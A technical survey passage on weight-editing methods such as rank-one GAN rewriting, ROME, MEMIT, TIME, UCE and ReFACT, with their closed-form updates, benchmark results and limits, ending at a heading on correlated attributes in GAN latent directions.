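The program can't determine from one example how widely to apply the change, so in the context step the user marks the same kind of place in a few more pictures, here the heads of four other horses. The program rescales the features at these places by $C^{-1/2}$, so that common variation counts for less, and uses the direction in which the marked places are strongest as the update direction. Applying a change takes about eight seconds on one graphics processor. Afterwards, horses in many poses wear hats, although the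 training photographs included no horses with hats.

### Tests on objects, watermarks and light

In a model that generates images of churches, Bau and colleagues replaced domes with spires and tested the edit on 10,000 images. Using a segmentation network, they found that 92% of the dome pixels had changed as intended. Unwanted change outside the domes scored 0.02 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means no difference.

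Fine-tuning all the generator's weights on the same example changed only 41% of the dome pixels and raised the LPIPS score to 0.36. Fine-tuning a single layer without restricting the direction of the change altered 81%, with a score of 0.29. Most of the gain in specificity therefore came from restricting the direction, and much less from editing only one layer. The spire edit used ten directions, so it wasn't strictly a rank-one update. Raters preferred the unedited churches in 63.8% of comparisons, which suggests that the edit made the images somewhat less realistic.

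Other edits had weaker effects. A rank-one update that turned domes into trees changed 49% of the dome pixels, with an LPIPS score of 0.03. In a generator of faces, an edit for open-mouthed smiles raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4% to 84.4%. Another method, which copies pixels between matching parts of images, reached 94.8% but changed the rest of the face much more. Raters found its pictures more realistic in only about 10% of comparisons. An edit to remove glasses left the side pieces and the distortion from the lenses on some faces.

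The church generator also sometimes produced text resembling the watermarks on stock photographs. In 1,000 unedited images, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most associated with the text removed it from the middle but left six cases at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left four and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one update removed every visible watermark. The researchers had used a picture that the 30-unit method had corrected as the update's target, but the update generalised better than that method.

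The last test changed a relationship between distant parts of a picture. A generator of kitchen images had learned that bright windows appear with reflections on tabletops. The researchers made 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, marked the reflected light, and searched for a rank-one change that would swap the bright and dim reflections. They tried each layer and kept the one with the lowest error. In the edited model, adding windows made the reflections fainter. This result is more surprising than the spires, but the evidence consists of example pictures, with no success rate or comparison with another method.

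### Rewriting an image classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the same update to networks that label images. Some of these classifiers were purely convolutional, as the GANs were, but they produced labels instead of images, so they help to distinguish the method from its use in image generation.

To help a classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads, the researchers took a picture of a police van on an ordinary road and made a second version with snow. The snowy road's features at the chosen layer's input became the keys, and the ordinary road's features at its output became the values. After the edit, the layer responded to snowy roads much as it had to ordinary ones.

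Editing with this single artificial example reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicles in snow, whereas fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. The researchers checked for damage on 246 test images that contained snow, where accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three more mistakes. They also edited CLIP, a model that matches images to text, which mistook household objects for iPods when they had a paper label reading "iPod". Editing the model to treat the word as a blank patch fixed all of these errors. Fine-tuning could fix many of them, but it damaged the model's responses elsewhere.

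Across a larger set of artificial changes, such as wooden wheels on vehicles, editing with three examples from one class often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed in those classes. The researchers considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by no more than 0.25 percentage points, so the small loss of accuracy was partly a condition of the test. The corrections in other classes are stronger evidence, and they could be checked against correct labels rather than judged by whether a picture looked plausible.

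Researchers continue to use this algebra on unreliable networks, including in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026).

### ROME

Meng and colleagues applied the update to a language model and called the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME edits the second of an MLP's two weight matrices. The key is the vector that enters this matrix, and the value is the vector that the MLP adds to the token's state. Because the map from key to value is linear, the formula for $\Lambda$ applies directly. The researchers estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

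To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key for the Space Needle. It runs the model on the name preceded by different short pieces of random text and averages the vectors at the last token of the name. Both this averaging and the context step for GANs are meant to find what stays the same across settings.

The new value is harder to obtain. In the GAN, a user can copy a spire that the generator has already drawn, but no finished "located in Paris" feature is available to copy for the Space Needle. ROME therefore searches for a vector $z$ that makes the model say "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the end of the name. It minimises

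$$-\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt about location, $p'$ is "The Space Needle is a", and $P_z$ gives the model's predictions with $z$ in place. The first term, averaged over random prefixes, rewards the new answer. The second penalises changes in what the model predicts the Space Needle to be, since an edit that moved the tower to Paris by turning it into a café would have failed. The search leaves the weights alone. Once it has found the vector, ROME writes it into the matrix with the rank-one formula.

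### How causal tracing chose the layer

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit with causal tracing, which runs a prompt three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts Seattle, while the researchers save every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third run, they add the noise again but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that state $h$ is the probability it recovers:

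$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer, $P_*$ is its probability in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ is its probability after the restoration.

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the sentence.

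To check this, they tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the name and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results, so on average the two methods located the same region.

### Results on CounterFact

The main test uses false facts from the CounterFact dataset. The scores below, from Meng and colleagues, are percentages for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. For efficacy and generalisation, an edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, by any margin.

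| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND, a trained network that predicts the weight change | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method in the comparison to do well on all three measures. However, its effect was weaker on rewordings than its generalisation score suggests. The new answer led the old one by 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt but by 62.7 on rewordings. On GPT-J, a larger model, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy and 99.1% for generalisation, while specificity fell from 83.0% to 78.9%.

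Edits to facts also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, even though they state the same fact. This is because a sentence that begins with Seattle produces a different key. The GAN edit is directional too, but that isn't a problem because someone who turns domes into trees doesn't expect trees to become domes.

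*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) gives a more general reason for incomplete edits. Unlike a database, which requires an exact key, a weight matrix also responds to partial matches, so a rewording with a slightly different key retrieves a mixture of the old and new values. The edit adds to the old knowledge in the weights without removing it.

### From one edit to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. An exact constraint for every fact would be too strict, so their method, MEMIT, adds the squared errors on the new associations to those on the old ones and minimises the sum. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between the wanted values and the current ones, the solution is

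$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ takes the place of $C$, scaled by a factor that sets how heavily the old associations count. For a single new fact, the update has the same direction as ROME's but a shorter step. With the numbers from the small example and $C_0 = C$, the new key would return 1.69 instead of 2.25, and the frequent key would shift by 0.14 instead of 0.25.

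MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, which were chosen using causal tracing. The method finds the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8, then edits the layers in order. At each layer, it divides the remaining change equally among the layers not yet edited, applies that layer's share, and recomputes the states before editing the next one.

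After MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts from the zsRE benchmark, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the rewordings, up from about 26% on both. Its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME to the same facts one after another left accuracy at 21.0% on the edited facts and 0.9% on unrelated questions. Because zsRE's unrelated questions rarely reveal damage, a drop this large means the model had largely stopped working.

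MEMIT remains a common reference point, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it as the representative method of its kind. However, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that editing GPT-J one fact at a time steadily lowered scores on neighbouring facts with both MEMIT and ROME, though ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT.

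*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) criticises MEMIT for having no term that explicitly limits its effect on correct knowledge already in the model. This seems too strong, because $C_0$ penalises changes to old associations. But it does so only on average, and the small example shows how an average can hide a large change to a rare key. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) links the loss of general ability to how far the edited matrix has moved from the original, and finds that smaller updates preserve more of that ability.

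### Damage to related representations

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied why changing one fact can disturb others. They trained a small transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three different circular orders. The training sequences stated which entity came one to four places before or after another. The model learned these facts with 94% to 99% accuracy, depending on the circle, and its internal representations of the entities formed rings.

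The researchers then edited single facts with ROME. They compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after each edit:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}$$

where $D$ is the table of distances and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Replacing an answer with the entity next to it on the circle lowered recall of other facts by about two percentage points. Replacing it with one two places away lowered recall by about 67 points, and four places away by about 75. The distortion grew with the distance of the edit, and in edits that corrected the model's mistakes it was closely related to the loss of accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). The researchers call this effect representation shattering. Even those corrections cost about 22 points of recall on average.

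This explains how an edit can be algebraically precise and still do widespread damage. If the model represents entities by their positions on a shared ring, moving one may distort the ring for the rest. The losses are probably much larger than they would be in a full-sized model, because a two-layer network has little capacity to keep facts separate. But Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B when they used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month follows another after a given interval. As the false answers moved further from the true ones, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. That experiment deliberately targeted one tightly organised group of facts, so it is weaker evidence about scattered edits to unrelated people and places.

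### Whether tracing finds the best layer

In their check, Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing on average across facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the two agree for individual facts. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, editing that layer should work especially well for that fact.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one and edited it at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked even though many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

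ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. The layer may therefore explain so much of the variation mainly because the last one fails. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and MEMIT, and they changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it or restoring the answer that the model gave to a noisy prompt. Across these conditions the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task designed to resemble tracing.

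Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override information from others. They still see value in tracing, which helped identify the last token of the subject's name as an important place, and ROME works better there on average. In their view, tracing shows where information passes through the model, which is not necessarily the best place to change it.

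A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behaviour resides where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case in which edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model. A weight edit and an activation edit may not be separate pieces of evidence either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that for any change to an MLP's activations along one direction, some rank-one weight edit has the same effect on that layer's output at that token.

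Some researchers have responded by trying to locate facts more precisely. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons, after finding that methods based on causal tracing perform poorly on some of its tests. It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research uses facts made up of a subject, a relation and an answer because they are easy to specify and score.

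ROME remains useful for editing at layer 6, whether or not tracing correctly explains why it works there. Hase and colleagues undermine the stronger claim that ROME works because it changes the place where the model stores the fact.

### Where the analogy stops

The update has the same form in GANs, classifiers and transformers, and $C$ serves the same purpose. In all three, restricting the update preserved other outputs better than ordinary fine-tuning did. The edits differ in what the key represents. The church generator's key represents domes across many images, all of which the edit should change, whereas ROME's key represents one named subject, and the edit should leave similar subjects unchanged. An equivalent test for the GAN would replace one church's dome while keeping the domes of similar-looking churches. Bau and colleagues measured change outside the domes, which is an easier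 test to pass than CounterFact's check on neighbouring subjects.

The edits also differ in where the new value comes from. A copied spire has features that the generator has already used to draw a convincing spire, so later layers can handle it. ROME's optimised vector only has to produce the right word without changing the model's basic description of the subject. The search doesn't require the vector to resemble a value the model would produce on its own, and other predictions that depend on it may go wrong. The contrast isn't absolute, because the kitchen edit also required a search for its effect.

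Every layer of a transformer adds to the same token states, so an edited layer may have to outweigh old information that it can't delete. This fits both MEMIT's use of several layers and the override that Hase and colleagues propose.

The published tests also differ in scale. ROME collapsed on zsRE after 10,000 sequential edits, while Bau and colleagues' opening example makes only three changes to a church generator, removing watermarks, adding crowds and growing trees from towers. They didn't test whether a GAN would still draw convincing churches after hundreds of rewrites, so their results don't show whether GANs would avoid similar damage.

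## Editing what a text-to-image model associates with a word

The church generator takes no text, so Bau and colleagues needed a user to point at the object to replace. With a text-to-image model, the user can name the object instead. The prompt affects the image through a text encoder and the cross-attention matrices that pass the encoder's output to the image network. Researchers can edit either part to change what the model draws for "roses" while leaving most of the image network unchanged.

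### Where words enter the picture

Let $c_1, \dots, c_l$ be the text encoder's vectors for the prompt's tokens. Each cross-attention layer multiplies every vector by two learned matrices to get a key $k_i = W_K c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V c_i$. In the last section, "key" meant a layer's input and "value" meant its output. Here, both are outputs of the matrices, and the text vector $c_i$ is the input that corresponds to the earlier key.

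Each image position supplies a query. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and keys of length $m$, the layer computes

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

The keys thus determine which parts of the image a word affects, and the values determine what it contributes there.

In *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) chose to edit the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers because these matrices act only on text. A word's key and value in a given prompt are the same at every denoising step and for every starting noise, so one change to the matrices affects every picture. The matrices are also linear, so least squares gives an exact answer, whereas the GAN edits needed gradient descent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the key and value matrices of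 the 16 cross-attention layers make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

### TIME

Orgad and colleagues' method, TIME, changes what the model assumes when a prompt leaves something unsaid. The editor supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "roses" in the destination prompt already carries some blueness. TIME pairs each source vector $c_i$ with the destination vector $c_i^*$ for the same token and discards the vector for "blue". It then looks for a matrix $W'$ that treats the source vectors as the old matrix $W$ treated the destination vectors:

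$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2, \qquad v_i^* = Wc_i^*$$

The second term penalises any change to the matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The same formula applies to the keys. TIME solves it separately for every cross-attention layer, which takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

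With a single token, the solution reduces to

$$W' - W = \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \lVert c \rVert^2}$$

Like ROME's, this is a rank-one update, which multiplies the gap between the wanted and current values by a row vector. ROME's row vector also depends on $C$, the summary of the layer's frequent inputs. TIME has no such summary and penalises change equally in all directions. The value for any other text vector $c'$ shifts in proportion to $c \cdot c'$, so the edit spreads to words whose vectors resemble the edited word's, even if the editor doesn't want it to.

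To measure this spread, Orgad and colleagues built TIMED, a dataset of 147 edits. For the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", the images for "a puppy" and "a chihuahua" should turn green, but not those for "a cat" and "a wolf". The researchers kept only the 104 edits for which the unedited model could draw the result when prompted for it explicitly. They generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to determine whether each one matched the source or the destination text better.

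TIME scored 88.1% for efficacy and 69.0% for generalisation. Specificity fell from 90.1% in the unedited model to 68.3%, although general image quality hardly changed. A larger $\lambda$ protects unrelated prompts but weakens the edit. In a small validation set of eight edits, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 increased specificity from 65.4% to 74.5% and cut generalisation from 67.8% to 33.1%.

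Combining many edits in one update made them affect other prompts more. With 82 edits at once, efficacy was still 89%, but specificity dropped to 47%. Orgad and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to balance the sexes in pictures of 35 professions. A separate edit for CEOs raised the share of women in the model's pictures of them from 4% to 35.2%. But an edit that produced more female software developers also produced more female CEOs. With one edit per profession, the average deviation from an even split fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Editing all the professions together reduced it only to 0.48.

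### Naming what to preserve

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced TIME's general penalty with a list of concepts to protect. Their method, UCE, edits the concepts in a set $E$ and tries to keep the outputs for a set $P$ as they were:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_{i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert^2$$

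Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^\top\Big) = \sum_{i \in E} v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} Wc_jc_j^\top$$

Let the columns of $C_E$ be the edited text vectors, let the columns of $R$ be the gaps $v_i^* - Wc_i$, and let $C_0 = \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^\top$. Subtracting what the old matrix would give from both sides leaves

$$W' - W = RC_E^\top\,(C_0 + C_EC_E^\top)^{-1}$$

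This is MEMIT's formula, and TIME's is the special case $C_0 = \lambda I$. The methods differ in their choice of $C_0$, which represents what they try to preserve. MEMIT estimates it from a sample of ordinary text, TIME weights every direction equally, and UCE uses the editor's list of items to preserve. UCE also adds each axis of the text space to that list, because the matrix in brackets might otherwise have no inverse.

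Protecting the words on the preserved list can increase the damage to unlisted words. Suppose that "doctor" has the text vector $(1, 0)$, that "teacher" has $(0.8, 0.6)$, and that the editor wants the value for "doctor" to rise by 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, TIME raises it by 0.91 and also raises the value for "teacher" by 0.73. If the editor adds "teacher" to the preserved list and keeps $\lambda$ the same, "doctor" rises by 0.81 and "teacher" by only 0.14, but the unwanted shift for an unlisted word with the vector $(0.6, -0.8)$ grows from 0.55 to 1.16. This example exaggerates the effect because it has only two dimensions, while a real text space has hundreds and so leaves more room to edit one word without affecting others.

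The target values depend on the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist's style, UCE gives the artist's name the value that the old matrix returned for "art". To tone down nudity, it uses the value for an empty prompt. To balance gender in images of a profession, it adjusts the target in small steps and checks the generated images after each one. Once the profession is close to balanced, UCE moves it to the preserved list. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, this lowered the average gender imbalance from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME and 0.31 for TIME with a preserved list.

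The researchers also erased between 1 and 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion, each time preserving the remaining artists on a list of 1,000. They then measured the effect on ordinary captions unrelated to those artists. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and LPIPS measures how much the picture differs from the unedited model's.

| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) |
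|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

With up to 100 erasures, the pictures changed but still matched their captions. At 500, the model was badly damaged. The list of preserved artists shrinks as the number of erasures grows, so either could have caused the damage. But when the researchers erased only ten artists and preserved 500, they found almost no effect on other artists. The number of erasures therefore seems to be the main cause.

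UCE's cleanest results came from erasing single objects, such as parachutes and French horns, without a list of concepts to preserve. A classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%, and its accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly. But a French horn has little in common with a parachute or a fish, so this test is easier than TIMED, which checks whether an edit to dogs affects wolves.

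### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Orgad and colleagues chose the cross-attention matrices by reasoning about the architecture. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* adapts the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used on GPT. The researchers added noise to the subject of a caption, such as an artist's name, and restored one layer at a time, at every denoising step. They counted a layer as causal if restoring it made the picture match the caption again, which they judged by a CLIP-score threshold set with human ratings.

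In the U-Net, causal layers were spread across the network and differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer, where image positions exchange information, recovered an artist's style but not an object, a colour or an action. One cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for actions. Overall, self-attention layers and ordinary convolutional blocks mattered more than cross-attention layers, which TIME and UCE edit.

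The result was much simpler in the CLIP text encoder, where only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token restored the picture. This held for objects, styles, colours and actions. In GPT, tracing had also pointed to the subject's last token, but in the middle-layer MLPs.

The researchers used this result to build an editing method, DiffQuickFix. It changes the output matrix of that first self-attention layer so that the subject of one caption produces the output that the subject of another used to produce. It applies the same objective as TIME to a different matrix, and an edit takes less than a second. After an edit to change the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the images' CLIP similarity to the outdated description fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The method also removed ten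 styles or objects at once about as well as it removed one.

The same edit to the self-attention layers further up the encoder didn't change the pictures as intended. The tracing results predicted where an edit would work, unlike in Hase and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J. But the test covered only one kind of matrix and one editing method, so it doesn't rule out successful edits elsewhere in the encoder.

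### SDXL, DeepFloyd and transformer generators

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single causal state again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-style encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a text model called T5. They suggest that the state appears only when a model relies on a single CLIP encoder. About 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layer.

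Basu and colleagues therefore tried a different test, LocoGen. They gave most of the cross-attention layers a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and gave a small window of adjacent layers the same prompt without the artist's name. If the style disappeared, the layers in that window controlled it. They moved the window across the network, measured the results with CLIP, and looked for the smallest window that worked. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers controlled style and two others controlled both objects and facts. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, and windows of three to five layers were enough. Five people compared pictures made with and without the swap and confirmed the expected change in 92.6% of cases.

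This result is compatible with the tracing results, even though cross-attention mattered little there, because the two methods test different things. Tracing tests whether one clean layer can bring back an attribute when the rest of the network has received a corrupted prompt. LocoGen tests whether the attribute disappears when a few layers don't receive the word. A layer can be necessary for a style without being able to restore it alone. LocoGen's test is closer to the task of an editor who wants to remove something.

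Basu and colleagues then applied a closed-form update like TIME's to only the selected layers. This removed styles and objects and updated facts in the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL, although style edits were weaker in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They could also remove a style by switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the selected layers' keys and values, but image quality fell as they switched off more.

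Closed-form edits failed in DeepFloyd, even at the controlling layers. Those layers varied with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the American president. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the T5 text encoder. In T5, every token can draw on the tokens before and after it, so much of the information about a subject ends up outside the subject's last token, the only one their method edits. This explanation may be incomplete, because later tokens in a CLIP encoder can also draw on the subject. The failure does show that a closed-form solution is of little use when applied to the wrong text vector.

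*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections, and researchers are still refining such edits. *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, repeats a UCE-style update to produce a sparse matrix. Newer generators with parallel text and image streams may raise a further difficulty. Once the streams have exchanged information, the vector for "roses" depends on the picture and the noise level, so an editor no longer has the one fixed input vector per word that made the cross-attention matrices attractive to Orgad and colleagues.

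### ReFACT

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) applies ROME's rank-one formula to an MLP layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. It computes the key as ROME does, but it needs a new method for the value because ROME's method maximises the probability of the target words, such as "Joe Biden", and CLIP's text encoder doesn't predict words.

CLIP represents a whole text by its vector at a special final token. ReFACT looks for the value that brings the representation of the edited phrase close to that of the target and keeps it away from other texts. Let $s$ be the phrase "The President of the United States", $x_1$ the target "Joe Biden", and $x_2, \dots, x_N$ a set of texts that includes the old answer and some unrelated captions. If $E$ is the original encoder and $E_v$ is the encoder with $v$ in place of the MLP's output, ReFACT minimises

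$$\frac{\exp\big(d(E_v(s), E(x_1))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(d(E_v(s), E(x_j))\big)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two representations. The rank-one formula then writes the vector into the layer. The whole process takes up to two minutes and changes 0.24% of the model's parameters.

Arad and colleagues tested the method on TIMED and on a new dataset, RoAD, which contains 100 edits to people's roles and to the appearance of things. One RoAD edit changes the Prince of Wales from Prince Charles to Prince William. The edited model should draw William for "the Prince of Wales in the park", but its images of Prince Harry should not change. The scores below, from Arad and colleagues, are percentages. They used a different version of CLIP to judge the images, so their figures for TIME differ from those that Orgad and colleagues reported.

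| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | No edit | 4.3 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| TIMED | No edit, but the prompt states the change | 97.0 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.2 | 64.1 | 76.0 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 |
| RoAD | No edit | 1.2 | 3.8 | 99.4 |
| RoAD | No edit, but the prompt states the change | 98.1 | 96.7 | 99.4 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2 | 42.7 | 75.4 |
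| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.4 |

ReFACT did better on every measure, but the RoAD comparison puts TIME at a disadvantage, because TIME is designed for source and destination prompts that share words. The researchers had to adapt it for pairs such as "The Prince of Wales" and "Prince William". ReFACT also scored almost as well with 90 edits in a row as with single edits.

When Arad and colleagues edited a celebrity to wear glasses, ReFACT often changed the whole face, while TIME preserved the person's features better. The text encoder produces one set of vectors for the whole image network, so a small error in how it represents a person can change their whole appearance.

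The method also worked when it edited layers where tracing had found nothing. It worked best at layer 9 on the TIMED dataset and layer 7 on RoAD, although edits to facial expressions worked better in lower layers. Hase and colleagues similarly found that edits to GPT-J could work in layers that tracing had not identified.

These tests use nearly the same criteria as CounterFact, including its lenient definition of success, so the results can be roughly compared with those for language models. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored higher for efficacy and generalisation than either image method did here, and it reduced specificity by only 2.7 percentage points. ReFACT reduced specificity by 16.5 points on TIMED and 3.9 on RoAD. Orgad and colleagues report that TIME reduced it by 21.8.

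By these criteria, the image edits are no cleaner than the text edit and often less clean. The comparison is limited because the datasets test different neighbours and because CLIP can misjudge a picture, an error that doesn't arise when reading a language model's output probabilities. The kind of edit may also explain part of the gap. TIMED changes whole categories with vague boundaries, such as dogs. RoAD includes many named people and roles, much like CounterFact, and its loss is almost as small as ROME's.

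### Changing the route from a word to a picture

A ReFACT edit changes which picture a phrase produces but leaves the image network unchanged, so the network can still draw anything it could draw before if it receives the right text vectors. RoAD requires this ability to remain. After an edit changes the Prince of Wales to William, the prompt "Prince Charles" should still produce Charles.

TIME works in a similar way, although its matrices belong to the image network. After edits that made the model associate professions more strongly with men, prompts that asked for "a female" member of the profession still produced women 99.7% of the time. TIME cannot give the model a new ability. Its success on an edit correlated strongly ($\rho = 0.73$) with how well the unedited model drew the result when a prompt described it in full. ReFACT has the same limit. To make an unknown person president, Arad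 and colleagues first had to use DreamBooth, a separate training method, to teach the model what that person looked like.

An experiment in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge* also suggests that a picture's content doesn't depend on the text route alone. The researchers added noise to the entire text embedding, not just to the subject, but restoring certain U-Net layers from the clean run still brought back something close to the original picture.

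Redirecting a word is enough to update a fact or a default, and keeping the old picture available is an advantage. Erasing a concept is harder. When UCE gives an artist's name the value for "art", the name stops producing the style, but most of the network that produced the style is unchanged. Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered memorised pictures from edited models by adjusting the text embedding directly, and similar attacks have brought back erased concepts.

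## Semantic directions in GAN latent spaces and the diffusion bottleneck

Redirecting a word changes what a prompt produces, but a user may instead want to keep a picture and change one attribute by a chosen amount, such as making a face look ten years older. Moving along a direction allows this. In a GAN, the obvious place to do so is the latent vector, because it determines the whole image, but diffusion models have no equally obvious place.

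### Finding a direction with a classifier

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for directions that control pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses in two face generators, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each one with a network trained on labelled photographs. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They then trained a linear support vector machine on the latent vectors of 70% of these faces to find a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction is the unit vector $n$ perpendicular to that boundary, and the edit replaces a face's latent vector $z$ with $z + \alpha n$.

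In the Progressive GAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the extreme faces held back for testing and over 75% of the other 480,000. The second group includes ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged people, that the scoring network scores unreliably. Moving along the directions changed the attributes gradually and could produce near-profile faces, which were rare in the training photographs.

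The same method found a direction for image quality. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 defective faces by hand, trained a boundary on them and repaired some images by moving away from the defective side. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, whereas Bau and colleagues had measured the improvement when they repaired images by switching off 20 units.

### Correlated attributes

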